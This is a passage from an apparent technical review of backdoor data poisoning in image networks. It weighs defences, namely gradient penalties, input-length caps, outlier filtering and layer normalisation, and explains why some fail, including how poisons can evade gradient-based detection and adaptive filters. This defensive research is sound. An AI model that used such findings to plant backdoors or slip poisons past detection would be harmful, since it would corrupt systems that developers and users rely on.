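The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor, but longer training restored most of it. After 450 passes, the network with the strongest penalty had about 79% accuracy and 71% attack success, almost the same as a network trained with a weaker penalty for 90 passes. These results don't support Granziol's claim that the method can produce networks immune to poisoning.

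One possible reason is that the penalty applies to the loss rather than the output. The gradient of the squared loss is the model's error times the gradient of the output, so it is zero at any training example that the model fits exactly, however steep the output is there. Longer training could therefore weaken the penalty.

A longer bandwidth appears to make a poison harder to detect with methods based on input gradients, although Granziol argues the opposite. A poison is hard to detect when its distance from the triggered input is small compared with the bandwidth, and a longer bandwidth makes this condition easier to meet.

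### Limits on length, outliers and layer normalisation

Simpler defences try to cap the influence of individual examples. One rejects or rescales inputs above a set length, which bounds even a homogeneous kernel. This would block a poison far longer than any clean image, but not Hayase and Oh's poisons, which were of ordinary length. In Peinemann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, only the trigger was unusually long, so a developer would need to apply the limit to test inputs too. It is unclear how well this defence works against attackers who know about it.

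Researchers have tested outlier removal much more directly against poisoning. Some methods remove examples that change the model in unusual ways, and others remove examples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite evidence that such filters fail once attackers adapt to them. According to Jia and colleagues, even filters with theoretical guarantees protect only the model's overall parameters, under certain assumptions, and do not guarantee any particular prediction. The results also depend on how a filter measures distance. For example, a truck image with a faint trigger and the label "deer" has a different label from its neighbours in pixel space, but in the features of a network that has learned the backdoor, it may lie among deer images with the same label.

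Layer normalisation bounds the kernel too, but Ziomek and colleagues tested it only on clean data. Hayase and Oh's one-image backdoor is more informative because they attacked a ConvNeXt network, which contains layer normalisation. They did not train the same network without it, so the experiment does not show whether layer normalisation made the attack harder.
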